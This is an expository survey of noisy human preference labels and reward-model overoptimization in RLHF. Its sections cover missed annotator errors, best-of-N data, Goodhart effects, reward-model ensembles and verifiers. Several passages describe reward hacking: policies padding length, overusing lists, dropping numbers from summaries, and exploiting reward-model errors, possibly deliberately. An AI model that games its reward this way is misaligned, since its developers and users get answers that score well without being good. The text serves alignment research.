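*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes an experiment with ten reward models trained on the same HH-RLHF pairs in different orders. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average margin between the chosen and rejected answers' scores was negative, meaning that the models on the whole favored the rejected answer even after training on that label. GPT-4 agreed with the label more often as the average margin increased, as expected if labels are least reliable on near ties. But a negative margin can also mean that the annotator mislabeled a pair with a clear winner, and GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' mistakes.

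#### Similar answers can differ greatly in value

Selecting pairs whose answers had dissimilar embeddings often helped Shen and colleagues' smallest reward model but made little difference to the larger ones. Larger models can presumably find the important difference between two similar answers without this help.

The result doesn't establish how well large models learn from near ties, because similar embeddings don't imply similar quality. A working program and a copy with one fatal bug would probably have similar embeddings, while two equally good poems on different subjects would not.

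### Errors that annotators miss

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a security error that a reviewer could easily overlook. A user asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder /safedir. ChatGPT's answer checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir", which looks sensible but would also let through a file in a folder named /safedir-old.

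Suppose the insecure answer is worth 2 points less than a secure alternative, but annotators miss the flaw and find the insecure answer slightly clearer. The table compares this case with a near tie and with an obvious 2-point difference. The last column is the true gap multiplied by the share of labels that favor the worse answer.

| | True gap | Gap that annotators see | Labels favoring the worse answer | Average loss from following one label |
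|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious difference | 2 | 2 | 12% | 0.24 |
| Near tie | 0.2 | 0.2 | 45% | 0.09 |
| Hidden error | 2 | −0.2 | 55% | 1.10 |

The near tie and the hidden error produce similar labels, but following a label does about twelve times as much harm when there is a hidden error. Collecting more labels would increase that harm, as it does whenever most annotators share a mistake.

#### How often reviewers miss bugs

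McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then had other contractors review it. The reviewers came from the pool that labeled ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per review, and could run the code and consult manuals. They still caught far fewer of the bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model trained to write critiques.

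The researchers attribute this mainly to the reviewers writing fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could outperform the models, so the experiment doesn't show the limits of human expertise. CriticGPT had an advantage because it had trained on bugs of this kind, but ChatGPT had not. The researchers had also asked for bugs that a model critic would miss at least once in three attempts, which if anything made the test harder for models.

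Inserted bugs are not typical of the errors language models make. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. A human labeler had already caught all of these errors, so they were probably easier to spot than the average error.

Annotators also appear to miss problems in ordinary training data, most of which is unrelated to code. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

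The difference between 24% and 6% overstates how much the critiques helped people find errors. The higher figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse than the average "flawless" answer. Some contractors may also have accepted criticisms that were wrong. Even so, the critic found hundreds of errors that the first annotators had missed.

Contractors who compared critiques of the same code agreed more often when they had a description of a known bug to refer to, so some disagreement between annotators may come from missing information rather than differences in taste.

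#### Help from model-written critiques

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. They often deleted comments they disagreed with, so their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but still more than reviews written without help. Critiques written by the models alone show the same trade-off, with longer ones catching more real bugs but also including more false ones. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would produce the best training labels.

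They also did not train a policy on labels made with this help. They assume that catching more bugs would improve the policy, but warn that critics could introduce consistent biases. If every annotator uses the same critic and it always misses the same type of error, the labels will be systematically biased across the dataset.

#### Errors that nobody checks

Some errors would be easy to find if annotators looked for them. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to reward only helpful and honest answers, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links, although clicking a link would have exposed the problem.

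The reward models trained on these choices had similar blind spots. In one test item, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The better answer admits to not knowing, while the worse one is fluent but contains false details, such as a total of 270 electors (there are 538). The reward models scored the fluent answer much higher. This was their worst failure on the test, though they did well overall, with about 86% accuracy. People wrote both answers, but the training data contained only model-written ones, so the example may be weak evidence about typical answers.

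### Changes within one annotator

The same person may label the same pair differently at the start and end of a long shift. A tired annotator might choose more randomly, or rely on something easy to judge, such as length. This could become a bigger problem as models improve, because careful checking takes longer when errors are subtle.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, focus more on sustained strain than on everyday tiredness. Working under heavy quotas or reading a lot of distressing material could gradually change which answers annotators prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strained annotators may favor answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation and are slow to suggest solutions or outside help.

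If a share $f$ of the labels comes from annotators in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing a validating answer by $\delta$, the overall share of labels favoring that answer rises by $f\delta$. In one illustration, 20% of labels are affected and $\delta$ is 15 percentage points. A pair that would otherwise split 50 to 50 splits 53 to 47, which moves the fitted margin from 0 to about 0.12. Optimization can enlarge this bias. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy's odds of giving the validating answer would be 3.3 times as high as without the bias.

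Labels from annotators who share working conditions may also shift together. Suppose that 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, each labels one pair, and the correlation between labels within a group is 0.1. Their labels would estimate an average only about as precisely as 48 independent labels. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure precisely, but doesn't change it.

These numbers are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to look for an effect but do not measure one. The evidence they cite that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, not from people comparing chatbot answers.

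Their most direct prediction is that annotators will prefer validating answers more strongly the more distressing content they have seen. Testing this requires companies' internal records of who labeled what and when. An audit would check whether an annotator's choices change over a session, after accounting for the topic, the models being compared and any changes in the instructions. A simpler test of ordinary fatigue would be to give annotators some of the same pairs early and late in a shift.

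The proposed pilot study needs only public models. It would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, a family of open language models, to test whether the measures of emotional style are reliable and can distinguish the stages. It couldn't show that the annotators' state caused any difference, because that would require annotator records or a controlled experiment.

### Building contrast into the pairs

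*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies a common alternative to showing annotators two random answers from the latest model. The developer samples N answers to a prompt and pairs the best one with either the worst or a random one of the others. With N = 2, this is the same as the usual comparison of two random answers.

The researchers tested it with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered prompts from UltraFeedback. A reward model picked the best candidate answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the resulting pairs. Training on 2,048 pairs, each built from 16 candidates, gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs, each built from two. The smaller dataset required generating 32,768 answers, twice as many as the larger one.

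Pukdee and colleagues explain the gain with a simplified version in which the rejected answer is an independent sample. Let $F$ be the share of possible answers that a given answer equals or beats. When there are many possible answers and no ties, the margin that the reward model should learn between two answers is close to

$$(N-1)\log\frac{F_{\text{better}}}{F_{\text{worse}}}$$

An answer at the 90th percentile is only about 1.1 times as likely as one at the 80th to win a group of two, but nearly six times as likely to win a group of 16. The log of this ratio rises from 0.12 to 1.77. Data from the larger group therefore separate the two answers much more clearly, and a reward model can make larger estimation errors without reversing their order.

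#### What wider contrasts leave out

With more candidates per pair, the dataset covers fewer kinds of comparison. If the candidates are independent, both answers fall below the median in a quarter of the pairs built from two candidates, but in only about one in 65,536 pairs built from 16. On synthetic data, two candidates worked at least as well as larger numbers with 8,192 or more pairs, and their advantage over eight candidates reached about 10% at 131,072 pairs. On UltraFeedback, larger groups lost their advantage as the dataset grew but did not fall behind.

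The effect on fine distinctions between strong answers depends on how the developer picks the rejected answer. If it is the worst of 16, the pair will almost never contain two strong answers. If it is picked at random from the 15 answers other than the preferred one, both answers will be in the top tenth about 5% of the time, compared with 1% for ordinary pairs.

A loss function that emphasizes large differences may also do little to improve accuracy on small ones. Touvron and colleagues modified the loss for the Llama 2 helpfulness reward model to require a wider margin between the two responses' scores when annotators had expressed a stronger preference. The version with larger margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but lowered it on the closest pairs from 54.5% to 54.3%. A version with smaller margins raised both slightly. The changes on the closest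 pairs are small enough to be due to chance.

Even when a strong model generates several candidate answers, they may not differ enough in quality. On school mathematics problems, Pukdee and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they made high-scoring answers more common among the candidates. The Llama model's answers already scored about as highly as the correct answers in the test set, so there were few plausible but wrong ones to learn from. Adding more low-scoring answers helped with safety. Developers with strong models may therefore want to include some answers from weaker ones.

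#### The cost with human annotators

The method is much less certain to save labels when people do the judging. Finding the best of 16 answers by comparing two at a time takes 15 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues give the number as $\log_2 N$, or four, which is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament rather than the number of matches. At 15 comparisons per group, 2,048 groups would need 30,720 human judgments, nearly four times as many as 8,192 ordinary pairs would need. The method would save effort only if people could pick out the best answer quickly, which is more realistic for images than for long texts.

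The labels in the experiment were also unusually clean, because the same reward model chose the best candidates and labeled the test pairs. Its labels were therefore always correct by the experiment's own standard. Human annotators make mistakes, and a larger group of candidates gives them more chances to pick an answer with a flaw they can't see. Suppose 5% of answers contain a hidden flaw that makes them look better than any sound answer. Annotators would then pick a flawed answer from about 10% of groups of two, but 56% of groups of 16.

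## What happens when the policy moves away from the labelled data

Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning both search for answers that the reward model scores highly. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a harder search turns up more of both. The top-scoring answers therefore tend to be overrated, even if the reward model's errors average zero over all answers.

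### How selection favors overrated answers

Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. This reward model is decent, since it would order 75% of random pairs of answers correctly.

On average, the highest-scoring of 16 answers has a score of 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average 1.25 of that score comes from quality and 1.25 from error. A perfect reward model would have picked an answer with an average quality of 1.77. The noisy reward model needs about 100 answers to choose from to do as well.

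Gao and colleagues give the general rule. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and both average zero, then

$$\text{expected quality} = \text{score} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the error has twice the variance of the quality, only a third of the winner's lead is real.

Under these assumptions, selecting from more answers always raises average quality. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average score of 4.58 and an average quality of 2.29. Error slows the gains and makes the score overstate quality, but it doesn't reverse them. Gao and colleagues did see quality fall, so at least one of these assumptions must not have held in their experiment.

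### Why quality can fall

Some errors may be rare but very large. Suppose one answer in a thousand also has a quirk that adds 10 to its score but is unrelated to its quality.

| Answers per prompt | Quality of the winner without the quirk | Quality of the winner with the quirk |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

The quirk rarely appears among 16 answers, but among 1,000 an answer with the quirk appears and is chosen on most prompts, so quality is lower than with 16. The drop is limited in this example because a much larger sample would contain several answers with the quirk, and the search would start to choose the best of them.

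No such limit exists when errors are heavy-tailed, with extreme values far more common than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies can then obtain an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference policy they started from. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. If the chance that an error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^2$, a policy could keep 99% of its behavior unchanged and devote the other 1% to answers with errors above 100,000, which the reference policy would write once in ten billion tries. The KL divergence would be only about 0.17, but the average score would rise by at least 1,000. If the errors followed a bell curve, the same change would raise the average score by less than 0.07 standard deviations.

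Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed rather than heavy-tailed, loosening the KL penalty lets the best policy become arbitrarily useful. They searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found the scores consistent with light tails. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the usual cause of the declines researchers have measured, though they remain a risk for future reward models.

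A more likely reason is that optimization produces answers unlike those in the training comparisons. If the training answers run from 100 to 300 words and the longer one usually wins, the reward model may keep adding points up to 1,000 words, even after extra length stops helping. Its errors are then no longer independent of the policy, because they grow as the policy's answers get longer. Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main cause of the fall in their experiments. Length might also correlate with quality without causing it, for instance because informative answers tend to be long. A policy that pads its answers would then raise its score without improving them.

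### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues could trace the whole curve because they had a gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, of which they held out 10% for testing. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, and the policy usually had 1.2 billion. The gold model always labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one, so the labels contained no noise. All the overoptimization therefore came from the smaller models' failure to reproduce the gold model.

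They wrote the gold reward $R$ as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains run out. With best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Halving $\beta$ doubles the peak's height and its distance from the start. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and a change in $\beta$ can matter much more. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 2, halving $\beta$ makes the peak 7.4 times as far from the start and 3.7 times as high.

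Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, not from a theory. The formula for reinforcement learning must be wrong very near the start, where it implies an infinite slope. But the best-of-N formula, which they chose using data up to N = 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. They couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the smaller reward models' own scores, which are the only scores a developer without a gold model can see.

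#### Reward model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models were more robust. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all of them, while $\beta$ fell smoothly with size, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so the gains lasted longer with a larger reward model.

More comparisons also raised the peak and reduced overoptimization, though the effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that threshold, larger models generally improved faster, but they didn't reach it much sooner. Gao and colleagues note that other findings inside OpenAI contradict this last result. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, whereas a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better.

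There was weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss would withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or more data. If that holds more widely, held-out loss would be more useful for predicting overoptimization than one might expect, given that it is measured on the old distribution.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model sooner. It started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may break down for policies capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which theirs could not do.

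The KL divergence at the peak depends on the method. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, partly because a policy's weights can change in ways that affect neither the gold reward nor the reward model's score. A divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the reward model's score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

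### What later experiments confirmed

The overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* fitted it to win rates judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed how much a policy gained at a given divergence, but did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

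*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models, both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped. Aouad and colleagues later accounted for the number of comparisons in a formula that combines it with KL divergence.

Coste and colleagues' results for the KL penalty are a little more encouraging than Gao and colleagues'. With a single reward model trained on noisy labels, a penalty of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but considerably reduced final quality. A penalty can keep a policy from going past its peak quality without raising that peak, much like the early stopping that Gao and colleagues compared it to.

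### When the scores are almost the same

Optimization can also fail because the reward model barely distinguishes between the answers that the policy currently writes. Suppose a policy writes answer A with probability $p$ and answer B otherwise. As training raises the log-odds of A, the average reward changes at the rate

$$p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$$

With $p = 0.5$, the rate is 0.5 at a margin of 2 but 0.005 at a margin of 0.02, even though the reward model still ranks A first. At the smaller margin, the objective is almost flat and provides very little training signal.

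*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* extends this to full language models. Razin and colleagues measure the reward variance, which is how much scores vary among the policy's sampled answers to the same prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. The same bound applies to the time needed to raise true quality. Training can therefore be slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, because the large differences in score may be among answers that the policy almost never produces.

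To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. The reward models they trained differed in how much of their training data came from the policy's own answers rather than from UltraFeedback. They also made a version of the true reward that ranked answers the same way but with smaller differences between them, and put all the rewards on a common scale.

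| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

A reward model that ranked outputs perfectly but gave them only slightly different scores improved the policy more slowly than much less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward. With longer training, however, the trained reward models stopped improving true quality sooner and sometimes began to lower it.

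Razin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between reward variance and the gain in true quality after one epoch. The correlation rose to 0.94 when they averaged variance with accuracy. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them built to have low variance, so the exact values mean little. High variance isn't enough without accuracy. Among four publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance one produced the largest gain in that model's own score, but the model was inaccurate and true quality didn't rise to match.

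Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, and Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that works better than another for one policy can work worse for a different policy. So a reward model that separated the starting policy's answers well might stop doing so later, especially if training makes the answers more alike.

#### Dividing by the spread

When the rewards within a group of answers are close together, subtracting their average and dividing by their spread restores their scale, even if they are close because the answers are equally good.

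Suppose the reward model gives four answers scores of 4, 2, 2 and 0. Subtracting the average, 2, and dividing by the standard deviation, 1.41, gives adjusted scores of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Four equally good answers to another prompt get 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99, where the differences are only error. Their adjusted scores are also 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training pushes just as hard on the second group as on the first.

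More generally, suppose that real differences in quality and the reward model's errors both contribute to the spread, and that the errors always have a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Spread of true quality | Quality after division | Error after division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

As the answers become more alike in quality, dividing their rewards by the spread keeps the total training signal the same size, but error makes up more of it. Independent errors partly cancel over many prompts, but the division amplifies a tiny shared bias, such as a slight preference for longer answers, into a strong and consistent signal.

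Adding a constant to the standard deviation before dividing would limit the damage. With a constant of 0.1, the top adjusted score falls only to 1.32 in the first group but to 0.09 in the second. To choose the constant well, a developer would need some idea of how large the reward model's errors are, and a large constant brings back the flat objective.

### Ensembles of reward models

If each reward model makes different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust answers whose scores differ widely between models. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

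Suppose the five models score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score another answer 1.5. Ranking by average score puts the first answer ahead, 2 to 1.5, because one model gave it a 6. Ranking by lowest score puts the second ahead, 1.5 to 1, and so does subtracting half the variance from the average, 1.5 to 0.

The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, each reward model in the ensemble of five had 44 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. With best-of-N, up to N = 12,500, the ensembles improved final gold reward over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 70% to 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance among its scores prevented visible overoptimization, but averaging the scores still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

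In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which did reduce performance. Ensembles also helped when the reward models were larger or had more data, so they do more than compensate for a small model.

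An ensemble of reward models helps less when its members share more of their error. In the earlier example with equal variances, half of the winner's lead was real. Averaging five reward models with independent errors would raise that share to 83%. If half of the error variance is common to all the models, averaging five would raise it only to 63%, and averaging infinitely many would raise it to 67%. Much of the error is likely to be shared in practice, because models trained on the same comparisons learn from the same wrong labels, and developers usually start them all from the same language model.

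#### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with human preference data. They pretrained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, then trained five reward models from each copy. At each size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. They disagreed much more about the answers that optimization produced, especially when they came from different pretraining runs.

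Ensembles with members from different pretraining runs were also more robust. When the largest reward models picked the best of several summaries, the chosen summary beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five runs. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score sometimes fell as training continued, most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles from different pretraining runs.

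Each reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt, so the lowest of five scores could simply come from the model with the lowest zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues made the models' scores comparable by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

No ensemble of reward models removed the errors that all its members made. In the preference data for helpful dialogue, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

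The ensemble members agreed in these cases, so penalizing disagreement would not have helped. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement within an ensemble is a good measure of uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad training answers, but that far from the training data all the members can make the same wrong extrapolation.

This is more pessimistic than Coste and colleagues' conclusion, and probably closer to what a developer would face. Human preferences contain habits that several reward models can all learn and exaggerate, while Coste and colleagues' labels came from a gold model with errors added at random. But Eisenstein and colleagues also used models to measure quality. One of their evaluators was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, and its scores showed less reward hacking than those of an evaluator that was not.

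Pretraining a language model five times is too expensive for most developers. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists cheaper alternatives, including several scoring layers on one shared model, separate LoRA weights for each ensemble member, and averaging the weights of several reward models into one. These methods typically vary only the later training, which helped least in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

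### Reweighting the old comparisons

Another approach is to retrain the reward model for the answers that the policy now writes. New comparisons between those answers would be the most direct way, but they require more labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be more likely to produce. The weight of a pair is

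$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(\text{chosen})\;\pi_{\text{now}}(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{chosen})\;\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{rejected})}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy writes the answer.

A larger dataset from the starting policy may not be enough to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. No reward model can match human preferences everywhere, so training finds the best overall fit to the answers in the dataset. Even with unlimited data, the best fit for the starting policy's answers is generally not the best fit for the current policy's. Weighting the pairs toward answers the current policy tends to give makes the reward model fit those answers better.

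In practice the weights vary enormously. If the current policy makes each token of a 200-token answer 2% more likely than the starting policy did, the whole answer becomes 52 times as likely, and a pair of such answers gets a weight of about 2,750. A few pairs would dominate the training. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to a small power, 0.001 in their main language-model experiments. That turns 2,750 into 1.008, so the pair counts less than 1% more than a pair whose probability has not changed.

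The complete method alternates between retraining the reward model and training the policy. Judged by a gold reward model, a 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries of Reddit posts beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three rounds, compared with 62.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The gains were smaller on a chatbot dataset. With GPT-4.1 nano supplying the labels and judging the results instead of the gold reward model, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

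It is much less clear that the weights deserve the credit. The method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. A separate set of single runs tested the parts of the method:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| With the optimizer and value estimates reset | 60.0% |
| With the KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
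| Complete method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Complete method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Changing the KL penalty alone accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. Stronger weighting didn't help in other tests either, where powers between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend. With weights this close to equal, retraining produces almost the same reward model, but with some new accidental errors. Switching reward models partway through training might help because a policy that has learned to exploit one model's errors can't fully exploit the next one's, much as with an ensemble. Retraining with exactly equal weights would test this explanation.

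The weights can't add information that the old comparisons lack. If the policy has started to write answers unlike any in the dataset, the dataset has no relevant comparisons to weight more heavily. The method also requires the starting policy's probability for every answer, which developers often don't have for public datasets.

### Verifiers and harder prompts

For some tasks a program can check the answer, so the policy has fewer errors to exploit. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, combined such verifiers with a generative reward model to train policies of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters at ByteDance. Verifiers scored tasks such as programming, where they could run the code. The generative model compared each answer with a reference. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct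 answer. For tasks with no correct answer, such as creative writing, an ordinary reward model picked the best of several answers from the starting policy as the reference.

The first attempt to improve the policy added 5 million new prompts to the original 1 million. The extra prompts, which needed no human labels, brought no improvement. Overall test scores peaked at about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

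On about 90% of the new prompts, the generative reward model rated the policy's answer above the reference, which was supposed to be correct or the best of many. The researchers read the answers and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference and used patterns that inflated the score. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores, as one would expect if selection had favoured answers that the reward model overrated.

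How long a policy kept improving varied with how the reward system checked its answers. Test scores rose throughout training on tasks with verifiers. On tasks judged by a generative model, they rose until about step 2,800 if the model had a correct answer to compare with, and until about step 2,100 if it did not. These groups also contain different kinds of task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checking method.

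Shen, Liu and colleagues then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores, after adjusting the scores for differences between subjects, and added them to the original million. They also trained on programming first, then added mathematics and later the other tasks. Compared with training on the original prompts, the two changes together raised the larger policy's overall score from 49.7 to 50.8 on one test set and from 34.0 to 35.4 on a harder one. In a human evaluation, its score rose from 64.4 to 67.6. Most of the gain on the harder test came from the choice of prompts. The smaller policy did worse when they kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%.

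A low reward score may mean that the policy has more to learn from a prompt. Selecting low-scoring prompts also excludes many on which the reward model overrates the policy's answers. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but either way, far fewer prompts were useful than were available.

The study also found signs of the flat objective. When two answers differed by only a few edits, the generative reward model that was not given a correct answer scored them almost the same, while verifiers still separated them clearly. The policy's answers became less varied during training, so small differences would have mattered increasingly on the tasks where the reward system was worst at detecting them.

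Verifiers also have weaknesses. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), rewards based on fixed rules became unstable as training continued on mathematics and a mixture of other subjects, and performance eventually fell, while a learned reward model kept improving the policy. Running a program against tests is fairly reliable, but a fixed rule for marking written answers can mark a correct answer wrong if it takes a form the rule doesn't cover, and a policy trained on that rule would learn to avoid that form.

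## Soft labels and losses that correct for noise

Ordinary training treats every label as certain. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin is large enough. A soft label replaces the certainty with a probability. With a target of 0.9, the loss for a pair with margin $m$ becomes

$$-0.9\log\sigma(m) - 0.1\log\sigma(-m)$$

With a target of 0.9, the slope of the loss is $\sigma(m)-0.9$, which is zero when the predicted probability is 0.9, at a margin $m$ of $\log 9$, or about 2.2. At larger margins the slope is positive, so gradient descent reduces the margin. Using the same target for every pair is called label smoothing.

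Label smoothing limits how confident a reward model becomes, but it doesn't change which answer the model scores highest. With smoothing, one wrong label in the three-option example would give the rarely compared option a lead of 2.2 instead of an infinite one, but a policy that maximized the score would still choose that option.

Smoothing shrinks margins further. On average, a target of 0.9 has the same effect as flipping 10% of the labels at random. If 20% of the labels are already wrong, the best prediction for a pair that everyone would judge the same way falls from 80% to 74%. A developer accepts this weaker signal to keep the reward model from memorizing wrong labels.

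### Iterative Data Smoothing

Instead of using one target for all pairs, Zhu and colleagues set each label with the reward model's own predictions. Each pass through the data has two steps:

1. Train the reward model on the current labels. These all start at 1 for the chosen answer, so the first pass is ordinary training.
2. Replace each label with $(1-\beta)\times$ the old label $+\ \beta\times$ the probability that the reward model now gives the chosen answer.

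They set $\beta$ to 0.7 for language models. If the reward model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.6 after the first pass, the label becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.72. If the prediction then rises to 0.65, the next label is 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.65, or about 0.67.

Predictions for rarely compared pairs stay near 50% because their labels soften faster than their margins grow. A pair that appears once in a thousand comparisons has little effect on the training step, so its margin barely moves from zero. Its label still moves towards the prediction at the same rate $\beta$ as any other, which soon closes most of the gap between label and prediction that would make the margin grow. For a common pair, the prediction reaches the observed share of choices before the labels have moved much, if $\beta$ is small enough.

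Zhu and colleagues analyse this with equations for a single pair and prove that the only equilibrium is 50%, however often people compared the pair. Training would therefore have to stop after the common pairs had settled but before their labels moved close to 50%.

That conclusion seems to come from a slip in the equations, which move labels for the less popular answer towards the probability of the more popular one. Under the algorithm as printed, all the labels on a pair move towards the same prediction, and everything stops when their average meets it. For small steps and a pair considered alone, this happens at the margin where

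$$m = k\,(s-\sigma(m))$$

Here $s$ is the share of the original labels that favored the first answer, and $k$ is the pair's share of the dataset multiplied by the ratio of the two step sizes. With $k=100$ and 73% of labels in favor, the prediction settles at 72%. With $k=0.1$ and a single label, it settles at 51% or 49%, depending on the label. So the method should work as Zhu and colleagues intended even without a carefully chosen stopping time.

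#### Tests on small problems and reward models

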